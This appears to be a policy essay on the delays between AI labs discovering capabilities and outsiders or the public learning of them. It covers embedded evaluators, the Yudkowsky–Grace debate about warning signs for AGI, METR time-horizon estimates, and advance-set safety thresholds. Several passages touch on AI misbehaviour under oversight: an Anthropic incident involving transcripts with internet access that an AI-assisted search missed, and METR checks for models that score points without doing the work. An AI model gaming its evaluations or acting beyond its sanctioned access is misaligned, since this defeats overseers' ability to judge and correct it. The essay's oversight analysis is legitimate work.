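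Selling Bitcoin in particular made sense. A bank can order its engineers to change its encryption, but nobody is in charge of the Bitcoin network, so its users must agree on any change. Standard Chartered, a British bank, cited this as a worry when it halved its 2027 forecast for Bitcoin's price to $100,000. Even the reduced forecast was more than double the price that Saturday, so the bank expected the network to make the change eventually.

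The companies finally explained themselves on Saturday, partly to calm people down. "The world is not ending," an American official told Caputo and colleagues. The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described a private effort by the agency to slow the technology down and compared it to a secret regulatory regime. If this is accurate, officials had begun to act before the public was told there was a problem.

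### Evaluators inside the companies

Every disclosure by a developer depended on the company deciding to tell someone. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders see more for themselves. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six members of METR's staff would have access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

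Embedded evaluators could most obviously shorten the delay between a developer discovering an ability and the first outsider learning of it. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have known about GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, more than six months before the public did. Embedded evaluators might also help the company itself notice sooner, as Anthropic's January incident suggests, since staff found that case only because they were preparing files for METR.

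How much the evaluators notice will depend on tools that the companies control. To search 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned them automatically for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. Six people each reading one of those a minute, day and night, would need almost three years. The evaluators must therefore rely on AI to choose what they read, and Anthropic's first AI search missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident.

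Evaluators would have less influence on how soon the public hears. An evaluator who had seen the cryptographic findings could have confirmed that the government knew, and perhaps how long it had known. But an evaluator would probably have accepted the companies' and the government's reasons for keeping the methods secret, and both companies' agreements allow them to remove sensitive material from a report. Evaluators also cannot speed up the work that follows disclosure, such as installing repairs or replacing encryption, which in Britain will take until at least 2030.

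## What the delays imply for warning signs

An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability early can help only if other people act on the warning. In 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would not act on warnings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because no sign of its approach would ever be clear enough for them to act without fear of looking foolish.

### The smoke-filled room

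His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to stay calm.

Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, somebody would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of the groups. Nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Only one of the 24 students reported it in the first four minutes.

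The students who kept quiet said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire. Their guesses included steam, air-conditioning vapour and a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, according to the psychologists' list quoted in Grace (2021), a long reply to Yudkowsky. Most claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to seem calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms go off when there is no fire. But an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

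### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm for AGI

People close to an invention often can't tell that it is near. By Yudkowsky's account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Everyone else is even less able to tell, because the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed team knows.

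Yudkowsky also argued that people can always explain away a sign of progress. Researchers learned something about AI when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Anyone could say the same of Go after 2016, although Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's methods were fairly general.

He also doubted that confident statements about the distant future had much basis. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was that programs would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored between 50 and 60%. Within months, researchers had one that scored up to 70%.

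He concluded that people would not generally agree that AGI was near until it arrived, so waiting for agreement would mean waiting too long. He borrowed Stuart Russell's comparison that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today.

The stories about inventors are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yudkowsky chose forecasts that had turned out wrong. He concedes that people also called flight decades away when it was. He claims that people say "decades away" whether a technology is near or far off, so a listener learns very little from hearing it.

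Events since 2017 fit that claim fairly well. He predicted that shortly before AGI, critics would still be pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. Models now do both. Yet in spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and nobody can yet show that this date is wrong.

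### Grace's reply

Grace agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with the part about alarms. She pointed out that real alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm mostly waited for instructions, then moved quickly when somebody in a safety vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, all ten people who died had been in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

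By her account, alarms work partly by waking people up and partly by making a noise that nobody wants to sit through. They also give cautious people an excuse to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement, often because a school or an employer has already ruled that everybody must go.

She argued that concern about other dangers has mostly built up without any alarm. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, others investigated, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence for the theory. Several countries then introduced bans. Biologists' worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few people and led to a conference at Asilomar in 1975, though some scientists opposed the worriers to the end. Hiroshima came closer to being an event that nobody could ignore, but Japan had not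 surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

Grace also noted that somebody has to build a fire alarm. Engineers choose how much smoke should set it off, and officials decide in advance what people must do when it rings. She suggested doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks early, getting respected bodies to agree what precautions should follow, and publishing how far AI is from reaching the benchmarks.

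In Grace's examples people had time to act, which they may not have with AI. The ozone layer thinned over decades, and the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA could pause their own experiments. She admits that gradual concern is not obviously adequate for AI, and in a footnote she suspects that coordinated action will come too late. So she and Yudkowsky disagree more about what to do than about what will happen. He wants people to act without waiting for agreement, while she wants them to keep judging the evidence and correct for a likely bias towards looking calm.

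She even doubts that the experiment proves such a bias. The smoke was harmless, so the groups who stayed in their seats were right.

### Was ChatGPT a fire alarm?

Of these breakthroughs, ChatGPT most resembles Yudkowsky's fire alarm. Its launch was weak evidence of technical progress, because the ability already existed, but millions of people saw it at about the same time and knew that others had seen it too. Within a year, governments had signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI. A minister who gave that warning in 2021 would probably have sounded eccentric.

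People who hear a fire alarm mostly agree that they should leave the building, but after ChatGPT, technology companies hurried to release their own models while governments worked on rules to restrict them. Even if ChatGPT caused all of the change in AI Impacts' survey, it moved researchers' even-odds date only to 2047.

ChatGPT was not an alarm by Yudkowsky's standard, because it produced no shared view of the danger or how to respond to it. It fits Grace's account better. She wrote in 2021 that asking "have you seen GPT-3 though?" was already a better way to raise the subject than confessing to a private fear. ChatGPT gave almost everyone a similar example to point to, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper.

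### How early a warning has to come

A warning is useful only if

W > N + I + A

where W is the time from the sign to the harm, and N, I and A are the times an audience needs to notice the sign, interpret it and act. Ozone depletion met this condition easily. Ability in AI grows while people wait, so the condition is harder to meet. If an ability doubles every d months, then after a delay of L months it has grown by a factor of

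2^(L/d)

If capability doubled every six months, it would grow eightfold in 18 months. Legislators who took that long to respond to a model would be regulating something one-eighth as capable as the models then in use. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so with a doubling time of three months it would be 64.

METR publishes the best-known estimate of d. Its staff paid skilled professionals to carry out software tasks and recorded how long they took. They then run each model on the same tasks, six times each, and estimate how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

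p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals H, p is one half. H is therefore the length of task that the model completes half the time, which METR calls its time horizon.

METR (2026) estimated in January that the best models' time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart in METR's 20 November update, close to the 131-day estimate, and says that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The table shows how much longer the tasks that models can do would become, at these rates, during delays like the historical ones.

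| Delay | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (R1's release to the fall in share prices) | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.06 times |
| 110 days (AlphaGo's private win to its announcement) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 13 months (AlexNet's win to R-CNN) | 4.1 | 8.1 | 22 |
| 18 months (the worked example) | 6.9 | 18 | 71 |
| 916 days (the GPT-3 paper to ChatGPT) | 26 | 127 | about 1,250 |

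At a doubling time of 131 days, the 18-month delay allows an 18-fold increase, more than twice the figure in the worked example. The bottom right figure is hard to take literally, since nobody has a test that could measure an increase that large.

The same arithmetic shows how early a warning has to come. In the invented example of the contract-checking model, legislators needed 1,124 days from the paper to the law, which is 8.6 doublings at 131 days each. To finish in time, they would have had to start when models had about a 380th of the ability that makes them harmful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that models become dangerous once they can do tasks that take an expert forty hours. Somebody would then have had to raise the alarm when models could do tasks that take an expert about six minutes, roughly what METR measured for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

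### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a computer can check the answers. The people METR timed knew no more about each project than a new employee would, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a full day of a professional's work. Horizons in other fields follow similar trends but at very different levels. The measure is therefore much more informative about hacking than about biological weapons.

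The chart also gives little information about judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks for the November update. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

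Horizons on real work may be much shorter than benchmark scores suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. He calculated that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, at 80% reliability, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Different definitions of a task may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

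Increasing task length by the same multiple does not always represent the same amount of progress either. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no scale for AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. The "eight times" in the worked example refers to task length, and nobody knows how much more dangerous a model is when it can do tasks eight times as long.

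The test is also running out of hard tasks. METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and as of January it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in those times, though, could make each model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The estimates are therefore good enough for working out the effect of a delay, which depends only on d, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular model has reached a dangerous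 level.

### Will people miss the dangers?

One reason for pessimism is that even the best-placed observers were late. AISI relied on an out-of-date judgement in its July 2026 tests, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents. On 14 January 2026, when the best model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that it would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast was much too conservative.

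The historical cases are weaker evidence because they were chosen in hindsight. Most also concern useful abilities, which nobody was under pressure to look for. Companies and governments do search for dangerous abilities, so they may find them more quickly than specialists accepted AlexNet.

Quicker belief has a price as well. Take a hundred striking claims of which five are true, and a warning system that goes off for 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It will go off 14 times on average, correctly in 4.5 cases and wrongly in 9.5, so about a third of its warnings will be right. A precaution is worth taking when

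p × D > C

where p is the chance that the warning is right, D is the damage the precaution would prevent and C is its cost. At p = 0.32, the damage has to be at least three times the cost. Repairing a flaw in banking software easily passes that test. Withholding GPT-2 may not have.

False alarms also make people slower to respond to the next alarm. Grace recalls leaving an Oxford dormitory for so many alarms in quick succession that by the last one she was fairly unconcerned about fire. If Naam is right about the charts, some of the alarm they have caused will have the same effect. The cases show that expert observers can miss a danger, but not how often, because nobody has kept a list of the warnings that came to nothing.

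### Are the delays shrinking fast enough?

Some audiences now respond to evidence of AI progress within days, whereas vision researchers took a year or two to change their minds about AlexNet. In February 2026 Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a technology world that sometimes seemed to follow every update of METR's chart closely. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra, who had not worked on it, responded the next day. A week after publication, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised.

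But Cotra and Davidson were already watching closely, and people can respond quickly and still misunderstand. Coast FM's article told readers that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months, when METR had measured the length of tasks AI could complete. Investors who sold IBM's shares in February 2026 reacted just as quickly, but to an ability that was not new.

The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the doubling time. If horizons double every 89 days instead of every 196, a delay must be less than half as long to allow the same growth. At the older rate, horizons grew sevenfold in 18 months, and at the newer rate they do so in about eight. The doubling time may shorten further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March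 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

The quick responses have also mostly involved noticing and interpreting. Acting still takes years when many organisations have to change their equipment, as with Britain's 2030 date for replacing encryption.

### Is it enough for developers and evaluators to notice?

If the public and legislators are too slow, perhaps they don't need to know. The best evidence for this view is the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, which officials could act on while the public learned almost nothing that would help an attacker. Grace's example of the person in the safety vest also supports it, since a crowd can leave a building quickly if one person with authority knows that it should.

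Developers are not reliable judges of what they have made. OpenAI's staff misjudged how people would respond to ChatGPT, and AlphaGo surprised even Google. Developers also lose money if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to sell. Repairing flaws or changing encryption takes the cooperation of thousands of organisations that have no evaluator at the developer. Keeping a discovery among a few people suits a flaw that they can fix, but it works poorly for a general ability, because other developers will probably reach it within months and everyone will then have to deal with it.

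### What might shorten the delays

Blind tests would help most with deciding whether a claim is true. The assessors dropped their suspicion that AlphaFold 2's makers had cheated after a test on a protein whose shape nobody knew. METR already keeps some of its tasks private, and its staff check results for cases where a model scored points without doing the work. But a blind test needs answers that somebody can check, so it can't settle most questions of judgement or fully test how much a model would help with biological weapons. Tests also need to be frequent. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow almost fiftyfold in the two years between CASP contests. METR is much faster, needing at least a week or two for each model, but its staff can't measure them all. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured.

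Giving outsiders early access can shorten the delay before anyone outside the company notices a breakthrough. Some of GPT-3's sceptics were won over once they could type in their own questions. Outside evaluators now get early access, but readers of their reports do not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it.

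Davidson's quick change of mind suggests that a trusted evaluator's conclusion can persuade specialists who haven't seen the evidence. But METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one is right. Wider access would make checking easier, though anyone who can examine a dangerous ability can also misuse or leak it.

A legal duty to report dangerous abilities would address the delay between a developer discovering one and officials learning of it. It would also record the date of the discovery, which is missing in the cryptography case. But a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard, so the law would also have to require testing. Officials would need people able to judge the reports, and an intelligence agency that learns of a flaw might prefer to exploit it, though it is some reassurance that the National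 Security Agency urged a faster switch in December. The duty would also last only as long as governments supported it, and President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

Of these remedies, only thresholds fixed in advance can also shorten the time it takes to act, because the company has already chosen its precautions. They come closest to the alarms Grace wanted people to build. She argues that someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't have to look frightened when it applies.

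Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows that people can still disagree about whether such a rule has been met. The company will consider the threshold met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the company's policy and METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. METR's central estimate was that the rate had doubled, but its range was about 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence is compatible with either view.

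A developer can allow for this uncertainty by setting a threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. If the precautions take six months to put in place and the ability doubles every 131 days, the threshold should be no higher than 38% of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every 89 days, the limit is 24%. A careful developer would set the threshold lower still, because a model's measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of two.
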